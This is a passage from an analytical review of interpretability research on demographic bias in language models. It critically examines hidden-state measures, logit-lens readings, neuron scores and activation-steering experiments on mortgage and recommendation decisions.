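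Bouchouchi and colleagues went further and used identical prompts for both measurements. Each prompt began with a neutral phrase and named one of 14 professions, as in "My friend is a nurse". The model completed each profession's prompts 60 times, and another model classified the person in each completion as female, male or neutral. The output score for a profession e was

bias(e) = (n_F − n_M) / (n_F + n_M + n_N)

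where the n's count the three kinds of completion. It runs from −1, if every completion is male, to +1, if every one is female. For the internal score, they estimated a gender direction v_l at each layer from contrasting pairs such as "woman" and "man", then averaged how far the prompts' hidden states pointed along it:

s_l(e) = average over phrases of h_l(e) · v_l

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced more female completions for professions whose hidden states leaned more female, and the rank correlation was high from the earliest layers. Bouchouchi and colleagues found a similar link for sports, but the correlations were weak and inconsistent for the controls, which were diseases, months, languages and colours. The controls' internal scores also varied no more along the gender direction than along random directions, whereas those for professions and sports varied much more. The measure therefore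 picked up gender associations and not just any difference between words.

This is good evidence that encoded and expressed stereotypes are correlated in these prompts. Bouchouchi and colleagues compared professions within one model, whereas the earlier studies compared different models or sets of word vectors, so the findings conflict less directly than they may seem to. Bouchouchi and colleagues' result does not imply that a model with stronger internal associations than another will also be more biased.

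A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the bias. If every profession's output score shrank to a tenth of its value, the order would stay the same and so would the correlation. A strong correlation can therefore occur even when the outputs are close to equal. The estimate is also imprecise because there are only 14 professions. With so few, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.54 to be significant at the 5% level.

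A general tilt towards one gender can also change the answers without changing the ranking. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), models that process images and text had to choose a gender for workers whose gender was unclear. Some or most of the models encoded florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female but answered "male", and the reverse never occurred. Predictions based on the internal reading would have been wrong for these jobs, even if the models still leaned less towards "male" for nurses than for electricians.

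Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026), in *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, found a more moderate link between internal and output measures of seven kinds of stereotype. The correlation was 0.55 in LLaMA-2-7b-Chat, so one measure accounted for about 30% of the variation in the other. In the older model BERT, the correlation was 0.39 and not quite statistically significant.

All of these studies concern stereotypes, so they do not establish that the differences between names in the mortgage study predict unequal lending.

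### FairGap: hidden states and recommendation lists

Like the mortgage study, *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) compares paired prompts, but its task is recommendation. In its benchmark, FairGap, six open-weight models receive a user's history of books, films or games and are to recommend ten more. The two prompts in a pair differ in one sentence, for example "The user is a woman" in one and "The user is a man" in the other. Similar pairs cover race and age.

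The output shift measures how much the ranked list changes. Let A_d be the share of items that the two lists have in common among their first d places. Then

output shift = 1 − [Σ 0.9^(d−1) · A_d] / [Σ 0.9^(d−1)], for d from 1 to 10

The denominator makes the shift 0 for identical lists. Lu and colleagues' printed formula omits the denominator and would give identical lists a shift of 0.35. Some of their reported averages are lower than that, so they presumably rescaled the measure too. The measure gives most weight to the top of the list. Replacing only the first of ten items produces a shift of 0.36, while replacing only the last produces 0.006.

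For the internal shift, Lu and colleagues compare the hidden states at the last token of the two prompts at four depths:

internal shift = Σ_l w_l · [1 − cos(h_l, h′_l)]

The weights w_l are larger at depths where a probe can better identify the attribute. By the cosine formula above, a shift of 0.001 at one layer corresponds to a difference of about 4.5% of the state's length, which is larger than the 1% in the mortgage study. For race in the film data, the average cosine distance rose from 0.00009 a quarter of the way through the models to 0.02 at three quarters. Cosine distance does not depend on the length of the states, so the growth of the residual stream cannot explain this rise.

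Lu and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the two shifts across users. Averaged over the six models, the correlation was low, ranging from 0.04 to 0.22 depending on the attribute and the type of product. For individual models, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.38. Users whose hidden states changed more were only slightly more likely to receive different recommendations.

The correlation also depended on where the researchers read the hidden states. For gender in the film data, the correlation for Llama-8B was 0.06 at the last token, 0.18 when they averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt, and −0.24 when they averaged them over the words that stated the gender. Because the sign can change with this choice, the measure is a poor basis for an audit, at least until researchers agree on where to read the hidden states.

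FairGap mostly does not show output parity. Output shifts were usually between 0.40 and 0.98, and a shift near 0.98 means the two recommendation lists had almost nothing in common. Lu and colleagues emphasise a minority of users whose hidden states changed a lot while their recommendations stayed comparatively stable. Both changes are judged relative to other users in the same data, so even two unrelated measures would produce such a group. When they split both measures at the median for one model, 23.4% of users had a high internal shift and a low output shift, against the 25% expected by chance. With a stricter cut-off at the top quarter, the figure was 18.4%, against 18.75% expected by chance.

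The large output shifts need a baseline too. Lu and colleagues do not report how much the lists vary when they repeat the same prompt. They always took the model's most likely next token, so repeated runs should mostly agree, and random sampling is unlikely to explain shifts this large. They also omit a more important comparison, a neutral edit such as changing the user's favourite colour. A model that writes a list item by item may choose a different first title after any small change, and that title then influences the rest. In one model, the average shift ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 depending on how the age cue was worded, although the ages also changed slightly in some versions. Without a neutral edit for comparison, we can't tell how much of the instability comes from gender, race or age rather than from changing any sentence in the prompt.

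## Readings from the last layers: is the group signal removed before the output?

The main evidence from measurement alone that Gemma suppresses race comes from its last layer, where the length of the difference vector falls from about 1,200 to about 8. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this drop as a "fail-safe" in which the model carries the racial difference through almost all of its layers, then flattens it just before the answer. They think instruction tuning produced this fail-safe.

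Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct shows a smaller drop. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tripathy and Buckmann describe growth across the 32 layers but state no last-layer value.

Gemma's two numbers may not be on the same scale, because the final normalisation rescales the residual stream at the point where the 150-fold fall occurs. If they were on the same scale, such a large fall in one layer would be hard to explain without some kind of suppression.

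### Was the last state already normalised?

Tripathy and Buckmann ran Gemma with Hugging Face's Transformers software library, which can return a list of hidden states that starts with the token's initial vector and then has one entry per layer. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* warns that some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it, but doesn't list them. The library's usual code for models like Gemma applies the final normalisation before adding the last layer's state to the list. The last entry is then on a different scale from the others, and the list doesn't include the raw state after the last layer.

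Tripathy and Buckmann do not specify how they recorded the states. They probably used the library's list, because their numbering also runs from the initial vector to the output of the last layer. If they instead captured each layer's raw output directly, the drop would need another explanation.

Some arithmetic shows how much normalisation could account for. Near the end of the model, a difference of 1,200 is about 1% of the size of a hidden state, so the state itself has a length of about 120,000. Its root mean square is

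120,000 / √3,840 ≈ 1,940

Dividing by 1,940 leaves a state of length √3,840 ≈ 62 and a difference of length 1,200 / 1,940 ≈ 0.6. The difference is almost 2,000 times shorter than before, but it is still 1% of the state's length.

The normalisation then multiplies each entry by its learned weight, which can lengthen the vector again. Whether a final difference of 8 is large or small depends on these weights. For simplicity, the table uses the same weight for every entry.

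| Learned weight | Length of the last state | A difference of 8 as a share of it | Change from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 13% | 13 times larger |
| 13 | 800 | 1% | none |
| 130 | 8,000 | 0.1% | 10 times smaller |

Only the result in the last row would count as suppression. With the result in the first row, the groups would be further apart at the output than at any point where Tripathy and Buckmann report the relative size of the difference. Gemma's weights are public, so anyone who can run the model can check which row is closest to the actual result.

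The cosine similarity of paired states also fits poorly with a fail-safe. It dips in the last layer, but it should move closer to 1 if the states for Black and White names were converging. Dividing a vector by its root mean square does not change its direction, so the dip must come from the last layer itself or from the learned weights. Unequal weights could easily cause it. For example, the states (100, 1, 1) and (100, 1, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998 because they share one very large entry, and the difference between them is 2% of their length. If the learned weights are 0.01, 1 and 1, the states become (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), and their cosine falls to 0.33. The weights lower the cosine by shrinking the large shared entry, without adding any information about the group.

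The dip is weak evidence that the *groups* diverge, though. Cosine similarity compares individual pairs, so differences specific to particular names lower it even if they cancel out in the average difference vector.

### Why the hidden states become so long

The residual stream can grow to a length of 120,000 because it is a running sum, to which each layer adds a vector. Across 48 layers, vectors of equal length would add up to a total about √48 ≈ 7 times as long as one of them if their directions were unrelated, and 48 times as long if they all pointed the same way. Later layers can also add longer vectors than earlier ones. Each layer normalises its input before using it, so the growing length does little harm inside the model, but later layers have to add longer vectors to have the same influence on the total.

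As the state grows, whatever earlier layers added also becomes a smaller share of it. If Gemma's state grew tenfold between layers 24 and 46, and the layers in between added the same vectors for both names, the difference would shrink from 1% of the state to 0.1%. Since it stayed at about 1%, those layers must have kept adding to it. They could do this without singling out race, because a layer whose inputs differ by 1% may well produce outputs that differ by a similar amount.

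### How to settle the question

For a fail-safe in the last layer to cut the raw difference from 1,200 to 8, the layer would have to add nearly the exact negative of the difference vector, with an error below 1%. Recording what the layer adds for each name would show whether it does this. It would be easier to report the relative length of the difference at the last layer, which Tripathy and Buckmann do not state.

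Credit scores would make a good control. Gemma clearly uses them, so a fail-safe against racial bias should leave the difference between high and low scores intact. If that difference also shrinks about 150-fold in the last layer, the drop is not specific to race. The base version of Gemma would be another check, because it has the same kind of final normalisation but not the instruction tuning that supposedly created the fail-safe.

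The margins could be equal even without a fail-safe that removes the group signal. Two randomly chosen directions in 3,840 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even a group difference that reached the output at full relative size might barely change the decision.

The drop could reflect suppression, rescaling or both. The arithmetic shows that rescaling alone can produce a large fall in length, and given the library's behaviour, rescaling probably contributed. The fall in raw length is therefore very weak evidence of suppression until someone repeats the measurement on a common scale.

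### The logit lens

The logit lens is a method that puts every layer on the same scale. It takes the hidden state from an earlier layer and applies the final normalisation and readout to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist. For the mortgage decision, this gives a provisional margin at layer l:

M_l = (u_A − u_B) · norm(h_l)

Averaging M_l separately for White and Black names would show whether a racial gap in the margin appears in the middle layers and disappears in later ones. Tripathy and Buckmann do not report these averages.

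The lens could reveal suppression that an audit misses. In the three-number model from the first section, one component subtracted 2 from Jamal's creditworthiness and a later one added it back. Between these two steps, Jamal's state is (−1, −1, 1) and his provisional margin is −2, while Greg's is 2. The lens would show a gap of 4 that disappears once the second component acts. In the simpler model that does not use the group marker, the lens would show no gap at any layer.

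Lens results are harder to interpret in real models. An intermediate layer may represent creditworthiness along a direction that later layers convert into a preference for A or B. The lens detects nothing until that conversion happens, so finding no gap before then would not show that the group has no influence. A gap can also be spurious, because the direction u_A − u_B may play a different role in the middle of the model than at the end.

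*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* notes that raw logit-lens readings are unreliable in early layers, which is one reason researchers developed the tuned lens. The tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer and applies it before the readout. This has a drawback for fairness research because the correction learns to predict the model's final output. If that output treats groups equally, the correction could learn to discard a group difference that the model itself removes only in later layers.

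In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) used a method closely related to the logit lens. They selected sparse-autoencoder features that responded differently to stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. For each feature, they then found the vocabulary token whose readout vector was closest to it in direction. A match counted only if it was closer than 99% of the matches for random directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, 4.8% of the selected features at layer 11 passed, compared with 74.7% at layer 31. If these features are typical, a logit lens would miss most stereotype information in the first third of the model.

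The result depends heavily on the autoencoder. Across all layers, 46.9% of features from one set of autoencoders passed, but only 8.8% from another set trained on the same Llama model. How closely a feature matched a word also barely predicted how much removing it changed measured bias. A direction's readability is therefore a poor guide to its importance for the output.

### Where stereotypes are readable and where they affect the answer

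Tumurchuluun and colleagues also compared the depth at which probes work best with the depth at which hidden states most influence the answer. They used questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one example, a grandson and a grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the grandson struggles with the app. The question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is "grandson", though "grandfather" fits the stereotype.

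A logistic-regression probe classified which of these kinds of answer was attached to a text, using the hidden states for the whole text and answer. Its accuracy peaked at layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and at layers 21 to 23 in Qwen3-8B (36 layers) and Gemma-2-9B (42 layers), then declined towards the output. The growth of the residual stream is unlikely to explain this decline, because a probe can adjust its weights to the size of the states. Stronger limits on the probe's weights lowered its accuracy but did not move the peak.

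This decline does not show that the group signal disappears. The probe separates stereotyped answers from correct ones, but the stereotyped answers also contradict the text, so the probe may partly be detecting whether an answer is wrong. A model could stop distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones in its late layers while still clearly representing who is old and who is young.

To estimate influence on the answer, the researchers used attribution patching. It compares a "clean" prompt, which should produce the correct answer, with a "corrupted" one, which should produce a stereotyped answer. The method estimates how much the corrupted run would change if it received the clean run's hidden state at a given layer:

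attribution_l ≈ (gradient of m with respect to h_l) · (h_l,clean − h_l,corrupted)

Here m is the score of the correct option minus the highest score among the other options, and the gradient measures how much m changes when each entry of the hidden state changes slightly. The formula assumes that the effect stays proportional for larger changes, so the model doesn't have to be run again for every layer.

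The estimated influence was greatest at the final layer in all three models, between 36% and 53% of the model's depth after the probe's peak. Some of this gap is probably unavoidable, because information that affects the answer may not reach the last position until late in the model. The linear approximation is also most accurate near the end, where only the normalisation and readout remain. A late peak therefore does not show that the final layers do anything special with stereotypes.

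A second comparison, more relevant to suppression, contrasted prompts whose correct answer goes against the stereotype with prompts whose correct answer agrees with it. Attributions in the late layers were consistently negative, and Tumurchuluun and colleagues take this as consistent with those layers shifting the prediction away from the stereotyped answer. But the attribution at a layer reflects everything accumulated up to that point, so crediting a late layer with the shift would require showing that the value changes across that layer. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B are also the names of base models, and a late correction in a base model could not be a product of instruction tuning.

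### A female signal that fades in images

The clearest layer-by-layer decline comes from the four image-and-text models in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, which received more than 800 images of workers of unclear gender in 15 occupations. The models split an image into patches and process each one as a token. At each layer, the researchers converted a patch's hidden state into a form comparable with the model's representations of words, then found its 20 nearest neighbours in a balanced list of male and female terms:

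leaning = (female neighbours − male neighbours) / 20

They averaged this score over the 5% of patches that leaned most strongly in either direction. The score uses cosine similarity, so it isn't affected by the growth in vector length that complicates the mortgage result. When they shuffled the gender labels in the word list, the signal fell by 98%.

For nurses and make-up artists, the female leaning peaked about 70% to 80% of the way through the models, then weakened but did not disappear. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it was weaker in the middle layers and fell sharply near the end, in several cases becoming male. The leaning was male throughout for firefighters and construction workers, and for most such occupations it grew in the later layers. The researchers describe this as an asymmetric filter that lets male associations through and suppresses female ones. The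 pattern was milder in LLaVA, where the female leaning shrank towards zero without becoming male.

A simpler explanation also fits these curves: the late layers could be shifting every occupation towards male by the same amount. If the shift were 40 points, a florist at +30 would end at −10, and a firefighter at −50 would end at −90. Female associations would appear to fade and male ones to strengthen, but the gap between the two jobs would still be 80 points, so the models would not have lost the information that distinguishes the occupations. Comparing the gaps between occupations at each layer would help to show whether the late layers remove the group signal or only shift it.

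The model does not use the states of the image patches after the last layer, because it produces its answer from the last position in the prompt. A collapse that happens only there therefore cannot have caused the answer "male". A decline that begins earlier could matter if later attention steps still draw on the patches. The researchers compared their score with a conventional probe and found moderate agreement (r = 0.52), but they report the probe's accuracy only for layers 4 and 16, which do not cover the late decline. They also acknowledge that they have not tested how much the curves depend on the method for converting patches into word-like form.

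The decline did not appear when the researchers removed the image and gave one of the models, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, only the name of an occupation. For nurse, florist and librarian, the female leaning grew stronger towards the output. They conclude that the late collapse is specific to images. This test is closer to the mortgage audit, which also uses only text, and it does not support the idea that language models generally erase group associations in their last layers. But the model was given only a job title and was not asked to make a decision, so the test did not involve treating groups equally.

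### Neurons in the last layer

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) found that group differences were largest in the last layer, at least among neurons. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers that a feed-forward step computes before it writes to the residual stream. They studied the base models Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and the Spanish-focused Salamandra-2B. The smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, has 8,192 neurons in each of its 16 layers.

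The researchers used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "The [Black/Asian] neighbor knocked on the door. The resident decided". They scored each neuron by how much its activity changed:

score = average over pairs of |mean activity on prompt 1 − mean activity on prompt 2|

The last layer had the highest average score in all 30 combinations of model, language and demographic category. It contained 79% to 94% of the 200 highest-scoring neurons for each category in Salamandra-2B, 54% to 80% in Llama-3.2-1B and 37.5% to 69% in Llama-3.2-3B.

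Scale is also a problem here, but in the opposite direction. The score is an absolute difference, so a neuron whose activity changes from 50 to 55 scores ten times as high as one whose activity changes from 5 to 5.5. If neurons in the last layer are more active in general, they will score highest for almost any change of wording. Martra and colleagues do not report scores for a neutral edit, such as changing the colour of the neighbour's car.

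High scores in the last layer would not be evidence against a fail-safe either. To cancel a group difference, the layer would have to write different vectors for different groups, so some of its neurons would have to respond differently to those groups. A layer that passes the difference on or strengthens it would probably show the same activity.

Martra and colleagues tried to distinguish these roles by setting the highest-scoring neurons to zero and measuring bias on BBQ. Bias fell in some cases and rose in others. For religion in Llama-3.2-1B, removing five neurons lowered the bias score on ambiguous questions from 5.33% to 3.67%, but the score on questions that contained enough information to answer rose from 3.74% to 4.63%. Removing 40 neurons raised both scores to more than 6.6%. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing 20 neurons lowered the ambiguous score from 6.00% to 1.50%, while the other score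 went from 3.84% to −1.67%, reversing the direction of the bias.

The researchers conclude that the neurons regulate how strongly the model expresses stereotypes and do not store the stereotypes themselves. Some neurons would push towards the stereotype and others against it. Since the score ignores direction, removing the highest-scoring few removes a mixture of both. A late suppression mechanism would need neurons that push against stereotypes.

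However, these changes are too small to support much of a theory. BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions on religion, so the fall from 5.33% to 3.67% means the excess of stereotyped over anti-stereotyped answers shrank by 10. Five answers switching from stereotyped to anti-stereotyped would be enough to produce that. The larger fall in Llama-3.2-3B could come from as few as 14 such switches.

Martra and colleagues also emphasise that the ambiguous and unambiguous scores across all categories moved in opposite directions in six of eight experiments on Llama-3.2-1B. If the two scores moved independently, this would happen in at least six of eight experiments about 14% of the time. Removing only the highest-scoring neuron for religion barely changed bias. The researchers suggest that the rest of the network compensated, but the neuron may have had little influence in the first place. They did not test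 removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the last layer, which would show how much the scores move without any targeting.

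## Adding the group signal: steering experiments on mortgage decisions

Comparing hidden states can't show whether the difference between them would affect a decision, so Tripathy and Buckmann changed the states while Gemma was running, a method called steering. They added the difference vector (the average state for Black names minus the average for White names) and counted how many mortgage decisions changed.

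The steered state at layer l is

h′_l = h_l + d · α · μ_l

where h_l is the state that the model computed and μ_l is the difference vector at that layer. The direction d is +1 for a push towards the Black average and −1 for a push towards the White average, and α is the strength. The remaining layers then process the altered state as usual. At strength 1, a push towards the Black average moves the average White-name state exactly onto the average Black-name state.

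Tripathy and Buckmann tried strengths from 5 to 40 at every second layer from 0 to 46. They do not specify whether they added the vector only at the last token, where they had measured it, or at every token. They steered 100 pairs of applicants, of whom Gemma had approved 32 with White names and 31 with Black names. Dividing each group by its original decision gives four conditions:

| Condition | Applicants | Push towards | Change counted |
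|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 White, approved | Black average | Approval to denial |
| 2 | 31 Black, approved | White average | Approval to denial |
| 3 | 68 White, denied | Black average | Denial to approval |
| 4 | 69 Black, denied | White average | Denial to approval |

The flip rate is the share of applicants in a condition whose decision changes.

In condition 1, steering at layers 18 to 24 with strength 40 turned almost all of the 32 approvals into denials. Steering in early and late layers had little effect. In conditions 3 and 4, few denials became approvals.

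The result for condition 2 is less certain. Tripathy and Buckmann describe two of their four results panels as showing Black applicants who had been denied and none as showing those who had been approved. Their design includes one panel of each, so the mislabelled panel probably shows condition 2. If so, pushing approved Black applicants towards the White average also changed few decisions.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the racial difference inside Gemma is relevant to its decisions. They suggest that regulators could require developers to show that adding such vectors does not systematically change outcomes.

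### How large was the push?

The difference vector at layer 24 is about 1% as long as the hidden state, so steering at strength 40 adds a vector about 40% as long as the state. If the two are perpendicular, this turns the state by about 22 degrees, compared with about 0.6 degrees for a natural difference of 1%. Even the smallest vector added in the experiment was five times the average difference between the groups.

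These percentages may understate the disturbance, because much of the state is probably the same for every application. If the part that varies between applicants were 10% as long as the whole state, a push of 40% would be four times as large as everything that distinguishes one applicant from another, including their credit scores.

The experiment did not test strength 1, but the paired audit is a reasonable substitute because changing the name produces the natural difference at every layer. Changing the name rarely changed Gemma's decision. The steering result therefore describes what would happen if the difference were many times larger than it is.

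Other steering experiments have also depended on unnaturally large steering vectors. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models prompts whose worked examples had scrambled answers, then used steering to restore the intended task. A Qwen model had to change verbs to the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English into Spanish. The researchers measured how much the hidden states naturally differed between scrambled and correct prompts. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the median difference, for Qwen and Llama respectively, while vectors of natural length had almost no effect. They chose settings where steering worked well, so the study doesn't show how common this pattern is.

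The researchers also found a case in which a model did use an edited state as if it had computed that state itself. They trained models to track a changing state through a series of moves, then altered the internal value of one intermediate state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match.

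Tripathy and Buckmann ran no comparable test of whether Gemma treats the added vector as information about race. They could, for example, have steered Greg's application at strength 40 and asked the model which racial group the name suggests. If the answer did not change, it would be hard to argue that the vector makes the model treat Greg's application as Jamal's.

### Would another vector have done the same?

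As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann steered with difference vectors from pairs of names in the same racial group. Because these vectors flipped far fewer approvals, the researchers conclude that variation among names cannot explain the main result.

However, the same-race vectors are also much shorter, and Tripathy and Buckmann do not describe any adjustment for length. As the arithmetic on name lists showed, a same-race vector could be only a tenth as long as the main one. At strength 40, its push would then be the same size as the main vector's at strength 4, which is lower than any strength they tried with the main vector. The same-race vectors could therefore have failed because they were too short, whatever their direction.

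One remedy would be to rescale the vectors to the same length and also test random directions of that length. Tripathy and Buckmann describe neither step. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used several such controls to study contrastive activation addition, the steering technique used on Gemma. Its steering vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average. The shift was near zero for three controls: directions of the same length, vectors computed after shuffling the labels on the examples, and directions that disturbed unrelated prompts by the same amount.

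This makes it plausible that the direction of Gemma's vector also matters, but each model needs to be checked separately. In experiments by Shih and colleagues, a Llama model responded selectively to the vector for its task, while a Qwen model also responded to several other structured directions of the same length.

A random direction is a weak control because it is likely to be almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses. A stricter control would use the average difference between applicants from two counties, or between applicants with common and rare names, rescaled to match the racial difference. If those vectors also turned approvals into denials, the effect would not be specific to race.

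### Moving late vectors to a middle layer

Steering in Gemma's late layers changed few decisions, although the raw difference between the groups is largest there. Tripathy and Buckmann wanted to know whether the late difference was still relevant to decisions or was just noise that had built up. They took the difference vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added them at layer 24, where steering works. They measured the effectiveness of a vector from source layer S as

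effectiveness = flip rate using μ_S at layer 24 / flip rate using μ_24 at layer 24

with the same strength α in both cases. The vector from layer 46 flipped every approval at strength 10, and the other late vectors also worked at lower strengths than layer 24's own vector. Tripathy and Buckmann infer that the model amplifies a signal relevant to decisions and learns to ignore it in its late layers.

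The comparison matches strength but not length. The vector near the end of the model has a length of about 1,200, and the difference is about 1% of the state at both layers 24 and 46. The size of the push therefore depends on how much the vector grew between those layers:

| Growth in vector length from layer 24 to layer 46 | Length of state at layer 24 | Push from layer 46's vector at strength 10 | Strength at which layer 24's own vector gives the same push |
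|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60,000 | 20% of the state | 20 |
| 4 times | 30,000 | 40% of the state | 40 |
| 10 times | 12,000 | 100% of the state | 100 |

With fourfold growth, the late vector at strength 10 gives as large a push as the layer's own vector at strength 40, so we would expect a similar flip rate even if the late vector had no more effect per unit of length. With tenfold growth, the experiment would be adding a vector as long as the state. Tripathy and Buckmann do not report the vector's length at layer 24, but they could compare flip rates at equal lengths to settle whether the late vector has more effect per unit of length.

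The late vector also depends on the earlier one. The residual stream is a running sum, so the difference vector at layer 46 equals the one at layer 24 plus the average differences in what layers 25 to 46 add. Unless those layers cancel the earlier difference, adding the late vector at layer 24 also adds layer 24's own vector, which can already flip decisions. The late vector could therefore work even if everything added after layer 24 were noise. An experimenter could test the later additions separately by removing the part of the late vector that points along the earlier one, rescaling the remainder and steering with it.

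Even if such a test succeeded, it would only show how the middle layers respond to the late vector, which they never receive in normal operation. Steering at the late layers gives more direct evidence on whether the late difference affects decisions. Even pushes of about 40% there had little effect. The model may have learned to ignore race, but there are several other possible explanations.

### The asymmetry

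Tripathy and Buckmann expected that if Gemma treated group information symmetrically, flip rates would be similar in conditions 1 and 2, and in conditions 3 and 4. Because condition 1 stood out, they conclude that the model's hidden bias works mainly in one direction. But the simplest kind of symmetric signal would not produce the pattern they expected.

Suppose that the effect on the decision margin is proportional to the push:

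M′ = M + d · α · g

Here g is the change in the margin for each unit of strength. Suppose g is −0.1, so pushing towards the Black average makes approval less likely. At strength 40, the margin falls by 4 in conditions 1 and 3 and rises by 4 in conditions 2 and 4. An approved applicant with a margin of 2 ends at −2 in condition 1 but at 6 in condition 2. A denied applicant with a margin of −2 ends at −6 in condition 3 but at 2 in condition 4.

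Conditions 1 and 4 therefore both flip, while conditions 2 and 3 don't. If g were positive, conditions 2 and 3 would flip instead. The applicant's original group makes little difference, because the two groups start only one unit apart and the push is 40 units long.

We would therefore expect the lack of flips in conditions 2 and 3 if the signal is symmetric. Only the low flip rate in condition 4 needs explaining.

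One possible explanation is that denied applicants are further from the threshold than approved ones. Gemma denied more than two thirds of the applicants, and its average margin is negative at low credit scores. The same push might therefore be enough to cancel an approval but too weak to reverse a typical denial.

Distances from the threshold would need to be quite uneven to explain the whole result, though. If margins followed a bell curve with 32% of applicants above zero, a push that flipped 95% of approvals would flip about 83% of denials when applied in the opposite direction. Gemma's margins may be much more lopsided than that. Tripathy and Buckmann recorded the margins, so they could check this by comparing approved and denied applicants who started equally far from zero.

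A large push in any direction might also make denial more likely by disturbing the state. This disturbance alone would flip approvals to denials in both conditions 1 and 2. But suppose that the racial direction raises or lowers the margin by 3, depending on which way the push goes, and the disturbance always lowers it by 3. A push towards the Black average then lowers the margin by 6, while a push towards the White average leaves it unchanged. The table compares these possibilities for applicants with margins of 2 and −2.

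| Condition | Proportional effect only | Disturbance only | Both | Reported for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flips | Flips | Flips | Almost all flip |
| 2 | No flips | Flips | No flips | Probably few |
| 3 | No flips | No flips | No flips | Few |
| 4 | Flips | No flips | No flips | Few |

The combination reproduces Gemma's apparent asymmetry even if the model treats race symmetrically. The mislabelled panel matters because, if condition 2 did produce many flips, disturbance alone would explain all four results. Steering with random directions of the same length would help measure the disturbance.

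Steering the model in both directions for every applicant would also be useful. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) does this in decision tasks with vectors for race and gender, applying eleven coefficients from −1 to 1 to each case. These small steps show whether an effect is proportional to the coefficient or appears suddenly.

Steering may change decisions suddenly. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural hidden states occupy separate regions and that later layers tend to pull disturbed states back into them. If so, steering changes behaviour when it moves a state from one region to another. It could then have almost no effect up to some strength and a large effect beyond it, and this threshold could differ between approvals and denials.

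Results from the other two models make it harder to draw a general conclusion about racial bias. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, steering works best in later layers and mainly changes decisions for applicants with Black names, which Tripathy and Buckmann describe as the opposite of Gemma's asymmetry. They do not say whether most of these changes were from approval to denial or the reverse. If pushing Black applicants towards the White average turned approvals into denials, the White direction would lower the margin, whereas if it turned denials into approvals, the vector would have the same kind of effect as in Gemma.

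In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering did not flip decisions reliably. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of the letters A and B fell below 50%, so the model would often have produced something else without the forced choice. A forced choice can hide this problem because the software records a denial even if A has a probability of only 1% and B has 2%. Tripathy and Buckmann suspect that the cause is the model's scale, and they don't treat the result as evidence that Llama resists steering. The pushes may also have been too large for this model. Knowing the relative length of its difference vector would help to check this.

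### Could steering open a route that the model does not normally use?

Even if the flips are specific to the racial direction, they may not reveal a process that operates in ordinary decisions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that activation patching, which copies part of a hidden state from one input to another, can produce the expected output through a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive.

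Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

y = 0 · h_1 + 2 · h_2 + 1 · h_3

The input normally reaches the output through h_3. h_1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while h_2 could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Suppose x is 1, and an experimenter copies in the value along the combined direction h_1 + h_2 from a run where x is 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The network responds as if its input had changed, but the change went through h_2, which the network doesn't normally use.

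Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an older language model, when it had to choose which of two people in a sentence received something. They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to carry the order of the names. Copying the activity along that direction from a sentence with the names reversed reduced the model's preference for the correct person by 46.7%, but copying the layer's entire activity slightly strengthened it. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. They concluded that the trained direction had activated a dormant pathway.

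Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such cases illusions. They argue that information in neural networks is often spread across many numbers, including combinations that have no effect on the next step. They also show that the test can reject a direction that the network uses. In the copying example, changing h_3 alone from 1 to 5 gives the correct output of 5. After the test removes the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, the output is only 1.8.

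Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the trained directions in feed-forward layers changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in the scores can matter even when the answer stays the same, because several components may contribute to the answer. Wu and colleagues' reply is persuasive about the limits of the test, but it does not show that every successful intervention works through a mechanism the model normally uses.

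Unlike the GPT-2 case, the mortgage experiment intervenes on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. It also uses an average of differences between naturally occurring states, which has no component in any direction along which those states never vary. In the copying example, such an average would point along (1, 0, 1), so adding it would leave h_2 at 0.

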